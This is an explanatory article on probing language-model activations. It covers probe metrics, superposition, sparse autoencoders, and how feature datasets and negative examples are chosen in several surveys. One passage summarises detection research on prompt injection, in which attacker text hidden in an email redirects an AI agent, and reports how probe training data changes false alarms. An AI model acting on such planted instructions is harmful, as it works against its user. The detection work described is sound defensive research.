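# Probing language models for many features: choosing concepts, building datasets and judging the results

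## What a probe is and what a survey of many features measures

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. The property might be the language of the text, the tense of its main verb, or whether a name in it belongs to a politician. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to find out what information neural networks contain internally, as opposed to what they output. A probing survey trains probes for dozens or hundreds of properties, usually in several models. Some collections of probing datasets are now also used as benchmarks to rank models or interpretability tools.

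Researchers usually call such a property a "feature" or "concept", though usage varies. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature" for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "feature" for a geometric structure inside the model and uses "concept" for the information it corresponds to. The first sense, in which the two words are interchangeable, suits probing better because a researcher has to label the property in the text before looking inside the model.

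### The numbers inside a language model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has one running vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains two components. The attention component moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

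h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

At any depth, then, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have written.

The MLP works in two steps. It first expands the vector, typically to four times its width, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. It then compresses the result back to the original width. Each number in the wide middle stage is a neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as "firing" when its value is positive. "Activations" are the numbers at a given layer and token, whether from the residual stream or the MLP neurons.

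A researcher can probe either the neurons or the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron has some chance of meaning something by itself. No operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream like this, so a feature there may lie along any direction, spread over all the entries.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) investigated whether language models internally separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Much of their data came from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 English datasets with 2,000 sentences each. BLiMP pairs each grammatical sentence ("These dogs like to jump") with a minimally different ungrammatical one ("These dogs likes to jump"). The sentences come already labeled, with 1 for grammatical and 0 for ungrammatical.

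They fed each sentence to the model unchanged and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token, a full stop or question mark, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They also subtracted the average vector for that token so that the identity of the punctuation mark could not affect the result. Each sentence now had one vector x and one label. They drew 1,600 of the 2,000 sentences at random to fit the probe and held back the other 400.

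The commonest probe for data of this kind is a logistic one:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The probe has one weight for each entry of x. It multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. The function σ converts s into a probability p. With two entries, w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and x = (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. Training looks for the w and b that give the lowest average value of −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples, where z is the true label. Confident wrong answers raise this average the most. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie.

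Li and Kim used an even simpler probe, the mass-mean probe. It has the same form, but w is the average vector of the grammatical sentences minus that of the ungrammatical ones, and b is zero, so there is nothing to optimise. The probe calls a sentence grammatical when p exceeds 0.5.

The probe is scored only on the 400 held-out sentences. When activations have thousands of entries, a logistic probe can have more weights than training examples, and it can usually fit any labelling of those examples, including a random one. Li and Kim therefore repeated the procedure 100 times with fresh random subsets and compared the results with those of "null" probes trained on shuffled labels. They called a probe successful only if its accuracy was significantly above the null and at least five percentage points higher. This margin was deliberately cautious, because probe results stayed between −2.62%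 and 1.65% at the word just before a sentence pair diverges in grammaticality, where there is no difference to detect. They concluded that the 25 models they tested, which ranged from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, encode grammaticality robustly.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, works well for Li and Kim because half their sentences are grammatical. Many features are much rarer than that. Suppose a test set holds 100 texts with the feature and 900 without it, and a probe gives these answers:

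| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe answers "present" | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Probe answers "absent" | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points more than a probe would get by answering "absent" every time. Precision, the share of "present" answers that are right, is 80 / 125 = 0.64. Recall, the share of real positives that the probe catches, is 80 / 100 = 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.71 here. It does not count true negatives, so these 855 easy cases cannot inflate it.

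Precision and recall are also informative separately. When a probe may use only a few neurons, Gurnee and colleagues read low precision with high recall as a sign that the neurons respond to many unrelated things, or to something broader than the target. High precision with low recall suggests that the neurons respond to something narrower, such as French nouns when the target is French text.

All three measures depend on a threshold, the score above which an example is classified as "present". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table above contains 90,000 such pairs. In 68,400 of them the positive is above the threshold and the negative below it, so the order is right. In 900 the positions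 are reversed, so the order is wrong. In the rest, both examples are on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show their order. The AUROC is therefore between 0.76 and 0.99, and calculating it exactly requires the full list of scores.

The two summary measures also differ in that F1 depends on the proportion of positives in the test set and AUROC does not. Reducing the 900 negatives to 100 at the same error rates raises F1 from 0.71 to 0.86, although the probe has not changed. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of positives.

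### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, so a strong signal along one direction registers faintly along others. If the hypothesis is right, many neurons will respond to several unrelated things, and researchers commonly observe such "polysemantic" neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

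A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate the overlapping directions. It rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer vector z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. In its standard form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in z, a penalty that pushes the network to use few entries at a time. Each entry of z is called a latent. (Much of the SAE literature calls latents "features", a term easily confused with the labelled properties that probes predict.) An SAE is trained without labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, whereas a probe is trained to find a direction that matches a given label. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that one can also train a probe on the latents instead of the raw activations.

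### From three properties to hundreds

Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given moment, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as heavily inspired by that work. In language processing, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. These are the fixed vectors that represented single words in earlier systems.

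Researchers soon began probing vectors for whole sentences. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested for three basic properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains, and their order. Classifiers recovered the length bracket from an average of the sentence's word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for always guessing the most common bracket, even though averaging should destroy information about length. Adi and colleagues believed the main reason was that an average over more vectors tends to have a smaller magnitude, which reveals the sentence's length. This result is still a warning that a probe can find information that is really present in a representation but that nobody designed it to hold.

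Alain and Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and found that classes became easier to separate in the deeper layers of a network. In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues widened the list of sentence properties to ten, including length, the tense of the main verb and whether two clauses had been swapped, with 100,000 training sentences for each. They argued that practical tasks such as judging sentiment are too complex to reveal what a representation contains, because a system can succeed at them in many ways, while a right answer to a simple question has fewer possible explanations.

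The lists have since grown. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven language models. Waldis and colleagues published the Holmes benchmark in 2024; its streamlined version covers nearly 200 datasets and 66 linguistic tasks, according to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026). Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested SAEs more than the language models themselves.

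Surveying many features shows whether a finding about one feature holds for others, though a single feature is much easier to study carefully. In the experiments of Adi and colleagues, low-dimensional averaged word vectors preserved which words a sentence contains better than more elaborate neural encoders did, but preserved word order less well. A researcher who ran only one of those tasks would have ranked the methods confidently without seeing that the other task reverses the ranking. A general claim, such as that larger models spread features over fewer neurons, needs evidence from a range of features. A tool that works on one hand-picked example may also fail on many others.

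Even with a longer list of concepts, probing can only find what someone thought to label. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed set of concepts may miss representations the model has developed by itself.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

People cite probing surveys in support of at least four different claims, and often shift from one to another. The most modest is that a probe can decode the feature from the activations. The evidence for this is a held-out score and a baseline to compare it with. Belinkov asks whether 87.8 is a high or a low result, which we can't judge without a baseline, since probes recover a surprising amount even from the activations of networks with random weights. Failure is harder still to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

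Successful decoding also doesn't establish what the probe's score tracks. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example in which T is 1 if a restaurant review is positive about the service and 0 if not, and N is the same for the food. A score equal to T ranks every review that is positive about the service above every review that isn't. A score equal to T + 0.5N does too, because the first group gets 1 or 1.5 and the second gets 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though the second also changes with the opinion of the food.

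A stronger claim is that the model stores the feature at a certain depth, in a handful of neurons, or along a direction of its own. Testing this requires comparing probes. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who trained classifiers on true and false statements at successive layers and found truth easiest to decode in the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. To test whether a feature has its own direction, one has to compare the directions that different probes find. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three models, found 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases decodable, but for most pairs of concepts, the parts of activation space that the probes picked out overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits.

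A probe can detect a feature that the model doesn't use, because a representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher has to remove or alter the relevant activations and check whether the output changes. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), probes identified programming concepts such as "while" and "try" with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every one of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. Switching off the neurons specific to a concept had clear effects where there were many such neurons and none where there were few, even though the probes did equally well in both situations. The probe scores therefore could not have predicted the results of switching off the neurons. The model may still use the concept where there was no effect, since the information may be in weaker signals across many other neurons.

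The last claim is that one model represents the feature better than another. Scores from two different papers can't support this claim. Both models need to be tested on the same examples with the same kind of probe, and the gap between their scores has to be larger than the variation between runs. Even then, Belinkov notes, the model that ranks higher by accuracy may rank lower by selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. He adds that models tend to differ in their training data as well as their design, so a fair comparison of two trained models may still not show which architecture is better.

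## Choosing which features to probe for

A survey supports claims only about the kinds of feature it samples, so the choice of features should start from the research question. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know how language models spread features over their neurons and whether larger models do so differently, so they needed very different kinds of feature, from capital letters to the programming language of a file. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs help people who train probes, so the relevant population is every classification problem those people might have. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how well models grasp English, so their population is the phenomena that linguists describe.

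Nobody has a complete list of any of these populations. Researchers choose features from a narrower source, usually the datasets they can download. Statisticians call this source the sampling frame. An average over a survey's features describes the frame, but whether it also describes the population depends on what the frame leaves out.

### Kinds of feature

A label can apply to a single token (this word is a verb), a span of tokens (this name belongs to an athlete) or a whole document (this text is in French). Of the 157 features that Gurnee and colleagues counted, 92 are properties of single tokens, 38 concern names or two-word phrases, and 27 describe whole sequences, so general statements about features from that survey are mostly about tokens. Waldis and colleagues also include features of pairs, such as whether two sentences follow each other in the original text.

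Features also differ in the values they can take. A binary feature is present or absent, a categorical one has several possible values, and a continuous one is a quantity, such as a readability score. Gurnee and colleagues turned each categorical feature into a set of "one-versus-all" binary ones, such as French or not and German or not. Kantamneni and colleagues also kept to binary features, because researchers mostly think of SAE latents as being on or off. Binary features suit tests of SAEs, but results on how models store them may not carry over to sizes, dates or degrees. Gurnee and colleagues argue that continuous features are harder to store in superposition, since a small genuine value looks much like interference from a neighbouring feature. Waldis and colleagues include some continuous labels, but they score classes with F1 and quantities with a correlation coefficient, and an average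 of the two has no clear meaning.

Frequency matters for a similar reason. In small artificial models, the most common and useful features tend to get their own dimensions, while rarer ones share. If language models do the same, a survey of common features would make storage look tidier than it is. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", because a model has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. But they picked them from the thousand most frequent word pairs in their text collection, so even these phrases are far from rare.

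Some lexical features, such as digits or capitals, can be read from the token alone, so a probe that detects them shows what the token's starting vector contains but gives little evidence about what the layers do. Syntactic and semantic features usually need the surrounding words, and factual ones, such as a person's occupation, may need knowledge that the text doesn't supply. The safety-relevant datasets among Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 cover toxicity, hate speech, spam and false answers to questions. These labels describe the text, not whether the model itself is deceiving someone, so good scores on toxic text are weak evidence that a probe for deception would work.

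### Where the labels come from

Rules are exact and take little effort to apply, but they cover only what a pattern can capture. Gurnee and colleagues used them to find digits, capitals and the parts of scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Templates can cover more features, but the sentences they generate vary only as much as the templates allow. For *BLiMP*, the benchmark that Li and Kim used, linguists wrote grammar templates from which a program generated the sentence pairs, and people's combined judgements matched the labels 96.4% of the time. Treebanks contain natural sentences that annotators have marked up with grammatical structure, but annotation is expensive, and using a treebank commits the survey to one grammatical scheme.

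Databases such as Wikidata provide facts about people that can serve as labels. Such a label describes the person, and the sentence may never mention the fact. Software can also assign labels. Gurnee and colleagues ran a code-recognition program on source files and kept those where it was more than 90% confident. This filter removes wrong labels but also files that are hard to classify, so the feature looks cleaner than it would on unfiltered files.

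Labels for toxicity or emotion depend largely on human judgement, which is noisy. A language model can do the labelling instead, but a probe's score then measures agreement with that model. When models and human labels disagree, it can be hard to tell which are right, as with CoLA, a set of sentences labelled by humans for grammaticality. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models from 2024 vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with the CoLA label in 25% of cases. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues treat the 25% as mislabelled sentences. Some clearly are, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the language models made some of the mistakes.

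### The 2023 survey

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, a family of open models that differ in size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but learned from the same text in the same order. Their features fall into ten categories:

| Category | Features | Share | Label source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency (subject, object, etc.) | 29 | 18% | Treebank |
| Morphology (tense, number, etc.) | 22 | 14% | Treebank |
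| Part of speech | 16 | 10% | Treebank |
| Two-word phrases | 21 | 13% | Exact match |
| Facts about people | 17 | 11% | Wikidata |
| LaTeX structure | 14 | 9% | Rules |
| Plain text (capitals, digits, spaces) | 11 | 7% | Rules |
| Natural language | 9 | 6% | Origin of the document |
| Programming language | 9 | 6% | Recognition software |
| Source of the document | 9 | 6% | Origin of the document |
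| Total | 157 | 100% | |

The seven models have 146 layers in total, so training one probe for each feature at each layer requires 22,922 probes. Gurnee and colleagues trained several times that number because they also varied how many neurons a probe could use and how they selected those neurons.

The paper's summary table adds up to 157 features, but its list of names has only 154, with one dependency feature and two LaTeX features missing. The grammatical labels are attributed to the Penn Treebank in the text but to "EWT", the English Web Treebank, in the table. The table is probably right, since the labels follow the English Web Treebank's scheme.

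F1 depends on the share of positive examples, p, which also varies by category, from 11% for each of the nine languages to 50% for whether a person is alive. A probe that always answers "present" has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), or 0.20 for a language and 0.67 for being alive.

### The 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues list their datasets by origin. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Datasets | Main label sources |
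|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, places and works | 30 | Wikidata, sports records, an earlier probing study |
| Two-word phrases | 21 | Exact match |
| News (topic, period, placement, reliability) | 13 | Publication records, online collections |
| Reasoning, truth and time | 13 | Question sets with answers |
| Medical and IT-support topics | 9 | Online collections |
| Grammar, paraphrase and inference | 7 | Language-understanding benchmarks |
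| Sentiment and emotion | 6 | Ratings, human judgement |
| Toxicity, hate speech, spam, machine-written text | 6 | Human judgement, origin of the text |
| Ethical scenarios | 5 | Human judgement |
| Programming language | 3 | Online collection |

Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, say in a post about it that they picked a wide range of challenging datasets to avoid "street-lighting effects", meaning looking only where it is easiest to look. One dataset labels headlines by whether they appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another labels texts by whether the second half follows logically from the first.

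Hard datasets are better for testing a tool, because a tool can't show any advantage on features that every method decodes almost perfectly. But a dataset can also be hard because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. The front-page dataset includes the headlines "Sebelius's Slow-Motion Resignation From the Cabinet" and "MI5 References Emerge in Phone Hacking Lawsuit", and only one of them is labelled as front-page. An editor's choice depends on what else happened that day. No probe could score perfectly on this dataset, and a low score wouldn't mean that the model or the probe was at fault. Front-page placement also isn't a feature in Gurnee and colleagues' sense of a property that most people would recognise in the text.

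The 113 datasets are also less varied than they might seem. Thirty come from the 2023 survey and 23 from a study of how models represent space and time, so almost half come from two earlier probing papers that share an author. Forty-eight come in groups of three, with each group made from one of 16 multi-class datasets. One group covers three New York boroughs, for example, and another covers three kinds of cancer.

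### Holmes and FlashHolmes

Waldis and colleagues were more systematic about the sampling frame. They searched 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, mostly from language-processing conferences, and found 274 that probed models for linguistic phenomena. They then assembled 208 English datasets in five groups. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* gives the size of each group:

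| Group | Datasets | Examples | Main label sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 75 | Parts of speech, sentence structure | Templates, treebanks, rules |
| Semantics | 67 | Metaphor, tense, semantic roles | Human annotation, templates |
| Discourse | 28 | Coreference, sentence order, rhetorical structure | Human annotation, original order of the text |
| Morphology | 19 | Subject–verb agreement, irregular forms | Templates |
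| Reasoning | 19 | Negation, speculation, comparing ages | Human annotation, question sets |

The split is approximate, since the appendix by Waldis and colleagues lists 26 datasets under morphology. They grouped the datasets as the source papers had, which produced some odd results. Sentence length counts as syntax, and main-clause tense counts as semantics because Conneau and colleagues had put it there, although Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that it could be syntax.

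The groups measure partly different things. Waldis and colleagues ranked 59 models by each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average between two groups was 0.55. Discourse agreed least with the others, at 0.44, so a survey that left it out would lose the group whose ranking is hardest to infer from the rest.

Running all of Holmes on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six days of GPU time to compute the activations and two more for the probes. A smaller version, FlashHolmes, drops the 18 datasets that require a licence, leaving 190, and trains on one in 32 of the remaining examples, which cuts the computation to about 3%. Waldis and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that this shifts a model's rank by at most about 1.5 places. The limit would be 0.9 places with half of the training examples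 and 2.6 with one in 512.

This is a good argument for cutting examples before features when the budget is limited. It applies to rankings over the whole benchmark, where errors on single datasets partly cancel out. A survey that reports on each feature separately can't rely on this cancellation.

### Dependent features

Three of the 2023 survey's factual datasets contain two opposite features each: male and female, alive and dead, Democrat and Republican. Everyone in these datasets has one label or the other, so a probe for "female" is a probe for "male" with the signs of its weights flipped, and its AUROC is identical. F1 can differ slightly because it treats the positive class differently. Counting each pair once reduces the 157 features to 154 distinctions.

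The same thing happens in a weaker form in larger sets. If every text is in exactly one of nine languages, eight of the labels determine the ninth. The natural languages, programming languages, document sources, occupations and sports each lose one this way, which leaves 149 features.

One-versus-all labels remain dependent even after this correction, though not by much when there are many classes. For m equally common classes, each label is positive with probability 1/m, and two of them are never positive together. The correlation between them is therefore

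−(1/m)² / [(1/m)(1 − 1/m)] = −1 / (m − 1).

That is −1 for a pair such as male and female, −0.25 for the five sports and −0.125 for the nine languages.

Shared texts are a bigger problem than shared labels. The text for all nine language features comes from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes might be detecting a style or topic instead of a language. If so, the error could affect all nine scores. The 67 treebank features, 43% of the survey, come from only 1,438 sequences. Some of these features also cover nearly the same tokens, such as punctuation as a part of speech and punctuation as a dependency.

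A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. Group the features by the texts they share, let m be the number of features in each group, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two features in the same group. If all scores are equally variable, an average over N features is as precise as an average over

N² / Σ m(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where the sum runs over the groups. With the treebank features as one group and the other datasets as eleven more, 157 features are worth about 35 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 14 if ρ is 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues don't report ρ, so these are illustrations, but even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent sample size.

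### How category sizes weight an average

A plain average over features weights each category by the number of features it contains. In the 2023 survey, grammatical dependencies count three times as much as natural languages only because the annotation scheme has many dependency labels.

This can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A averages 0.90 on the treebank features and 0.70 on everything else, while model B averages 0.82 and 0.75:

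| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 67 treebank features | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 90 other features | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average over features | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Average over the ten categories | 0.760 | 0.771 |

Model A has the higher average when every feature is weighted equally, but model B does when every category is weighted equally. Gurnee and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by averaging within categories and plotting each category separately, although they average over all features when comparing ways of selecting neurons.

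Equal weights for categories aren't neutral either. In Holmes, they would make each morphology dataset count about four times as much as each syntax dataset, and moving a dataset from one group to another would change the weights of the datasets in both. A few sources can also dominate within groups. BLiMP and a similar collection called Zorro supply 88 of the 208 datasets, and the task in all 88 is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable. Of the 67 semantics datasets, 20 concern a single phenomenon, semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant in an event physically exists). I would read the category scores first, and trust an overall average only if the ranking stayed the same under both weightings.

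### Where selection bias comes in

The most common source of bias is convenience. The 274 studies that Waldis and colleagues reviewed covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very unevenly. Researchers had tried 72% of the tasks on BERT, an early model from Google, and hardly any on the larger models that were recent at the time. Even part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been tried on only 23% of the models. Studies proposing new probing methods used just 36 of the 289 tasks. Waldis and colleagues note that complex annotation, especially of discourse, takes a lot of time and money, which probably helps explain why Holmes covers syntax so much more than discourse. They also built Holmes largely from existing resources, so it has some of the same bias toward convenient tasks.

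Dropping features after they fail does more damage, because it predictably makes the results look better than they are. Gurnee and colleagues tried two further sets of features: whether a factual statement is false, and whether a word has a particular prefix or suffix. Neither could be decoded well from a few neurons. For false statements, accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. They report this in an appendix, but neither set appears in their list of features, so anyone who reads only the main results will get too favourable an impression of how often a few neurons are enough.

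It is impossible to tell whether probe results influenced which 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues kept. The datasets are numbered from 5 to 163, with 46 numbers unused. Kantamneni and colleagues explain that they had collected the datasets for other purposes and discarded some, but they don't say why. The discarded datasets may have been duplicates, broken files or datasets on which no probe worked.

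Even a perfect sample of human categories may not match the categories a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues looked for passive verbs and found a neuron that responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also discuss an even clearer example, a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to decode from its activations whether each square held a black or a white piece. Later work found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "belongs to the opponent". Someone who used only the black-and-white labels would have recorded the feature as missing, even though the information was there in linear form.

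### A written sampling plan

The remedy for most of these problems is to write down the selection before training any probes. None of the three surveys describes having done this, and it costs little. For a survey of whether larger models store features in fewer neurons, a plan might contain the following:

1. The claim and the population. For example: properties of English text on which two people agree at least 90% of the time.
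2. The frame for each category, such as all labels in a treebank or all Wikidata properties of people, and a random draw from it in place of a hand-picked list.
3. The number of features per category. Five categories with ten features each, half of them common and half rare, would make 50.
4. A rule for dependent features. Complementary labels count once, and a set of one-versus-all labels counts as one family with one average score.
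5. The unit, the type of value and the label source for each feature, with a human check on a sample of the labels.
6. The weights for any overall average.
7. Grounds for exclusion that don't depend on how well a probe does, such as having fewer than 500 positive examples.
8. An alternative way of drawing the category for features where a mismatch seems likely, for instance "athlete" alongside "basketball player".

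The plan also needs a log that keeps a row for every feature, including those that never get a dataset and those whose probes fail. Suppose that datasets can't be built for ten of the 50 features, and that probes beat the baseline on 30 of the other 40. Reporting only the successes would give 30 out of 30. Leaving out the ten features without datasets would give 75%. With the full log, readers can see that the true figure for the sample is between 60%, if all ten would have failed, and 80%, if all ten would have succeeded. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since a rate of 60% across 50 independent features has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

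## Building the examples for each feature

Every feature in a survey needs texts that have it and texts that don't. The positive examples are usually easier to build, because the feature's definition specifies what they must contain. The negative examples determine what the probe has to ignore, so two probes trained with the same positives but different negatives can detect different things.

### Near and far negatives

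Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with the feature "is a politician". If the positives are politicians' names and the negatives are other people's names, a direction that responds to all political content, including "The Democratic Party", separates the groups as well as a direction for politicians, so the probe may detect "political" instead. If the negatives are random tokens, hardly any of them refer to people, so the probe may detect "person".

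Some simple arithmetic shows how to mix the two kinds. Call "person" and "political" rivals: properties that all the positives have and that a probe could detect in place of the target. A detector for a rival flags every positive, plus the share q of the negatives that also have the rival property. If half the dataset is positive, its accuracy is

1 − q/2.

A probe with 95% accuracy can therefore be just a "person" detector unless more than 10% of the negative examples are people. For a probe with 85% accuracy, the threshold is 30%.

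Combinations of rivals matter too. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear probe can add a direction for "red" to one for "triangle" and seem to have found a "red triangle" feature. A probe could add "person" to "political" in the same way. The negatives that expose this are people who work in politics but aren't politicians, such as political journalists. The table gives the accuracy of each rival detector under different mixes:

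| Negatives | "Person" | "Political" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside politics | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random tokens | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Half people outside politics, half political text without people | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| A quarter each: the two groups above, political journalists, random tokens | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

The rule is therefore to list the properties all the positives share, make sure that each property and each likely combination also occurs in a sizeable part of the negatives, and fill the rest of the negatives with random text. The random text is meant to catch false positives that nobody anticipated. It also helps to report the false-positive rate separately for each group of negatives, since those rates don't depend on how the groups are mixed.

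The 2023 survey did not follow this rule for its facts about people. In each occupation's dataset, 17% of the examples are people with that occupation and the rest are people with the other five, so none of the negatives are political things other than people. The sports datasets have the same design, and its effects are visible in the results. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to almost anything about the sport. The ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada. Similar errors occur with image models. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the false positives of a probe for "building" suggested that it relied on the sky.

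Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how much the negatives matter by changing the training data and keeping the classifier fixed. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. The usual negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath added "clean twins", which are the same moments in runs without an attack, and "look-alikes", which are harmless notices in the attack's formatting. The figures are medians over six models, for applications that also appeared in training:

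| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Each kind of added example reduced false alarms most on examples of the same kind. Clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than exact twins, and probes trained with them still flagged 45% of the twins. The usual test would not have shown these differences, because every probe scored an AUROC near 1 on it.

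Near negatives can also lower recall. In applications not included in training, the same classifier caught 89% of injections written as plain text when trained on the usual data, but only 58% when trained with all the additions. The retrained probe gave lower scores in new applications, so fewer attacks scored above its fixed threshold. Anyone who adds near negatives should recheck the threshold.

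### Four constructions from the 2023 survey

The two-word phrases are the clearest example of near negatives. For a phrase such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues aimed to collect 2,000 sequences of 24 tokens ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" plus some other word, and 4,000 ending in "security" after some other word. The probe reads the last token. A detector for the word "security" would score perfectly if the only negatives were those ending in "social" plus another word, because none of them end in "security". With the full set, it would flag 4,000 negatives along with the 2,000 positives, so its precision would be one third.

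They also kept only phrases in which neither word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. For example, "social" must be followed by something other than "security" at least 70% of the time, and "security" must be preceded by something other than "social" at least as often. Without this limit, one word could identify the phrase nearly as well as both together, and there would be little text to draw negatives from. Suitable text still seems to have run short, since the finished dataset has 167,959 sequences for 21 phrases, about 8,000 per phrase instead of 10,000.

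These datasets have near negatives but no far ones, so they cannot reveal whether a neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. Many single neurons separated a phrase from its two kinds of negative almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested these neurons on a much larger body of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One that fired on "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven".

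For facts about people, they searched a large text collection for names from Wikidata and kept up to 128 tokens ending with the name. No name appears more than three times in a dataset, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by memorising individuals. The probe uses only the activations at the surname, because first names correlate with properties such as gender. But those activations can still contain information from the preceding text, which may include "she" or "Senator", so a good score doesn't show that the model recalled a fact about the person.

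The negative examples for "past tense" need to be verbs. If they included nouns and commas, a detector for verbs would do well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the negatives for features like tense only from tokens of the same class. They did not restrict the tokens for part of speech, which every token has.

For LaTeX features with a natural opposite, such as numerator and denominator, half the negatives come from the opposite and half are random tokens. A detector for "inside a fraction" would flag about half the negatives, so with 26% positives, the average for the LaTeX data, its precision would be only 0.41. The random half stops a probe from succeeding just by telling numerators from denominators. These features also need a rule for where they begin. In this survey, everything inside the braces of a subscript counts as subscript, but the symbols that open it don't.

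### Which token to read

A 500-token text gives 500 activation vectors at each layer. If the label describes the whole text, the researcher has to reduce these vectors to one vector or one score.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues mostly probe the activations at the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, only the activations at this position can reflect the entire text. But they may not contain everything the model computed at earlier positions, so a failed probe at the last token doesn't show that the information was absent at every position. The result can also depend on which token comes last, which is one of the surface cues that the next section covers.

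Averaging uses every token. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, the score of the average vector is the same as the average of the scores:

w · x̄ + b = (1/n) Σ (w · xₜ + b).

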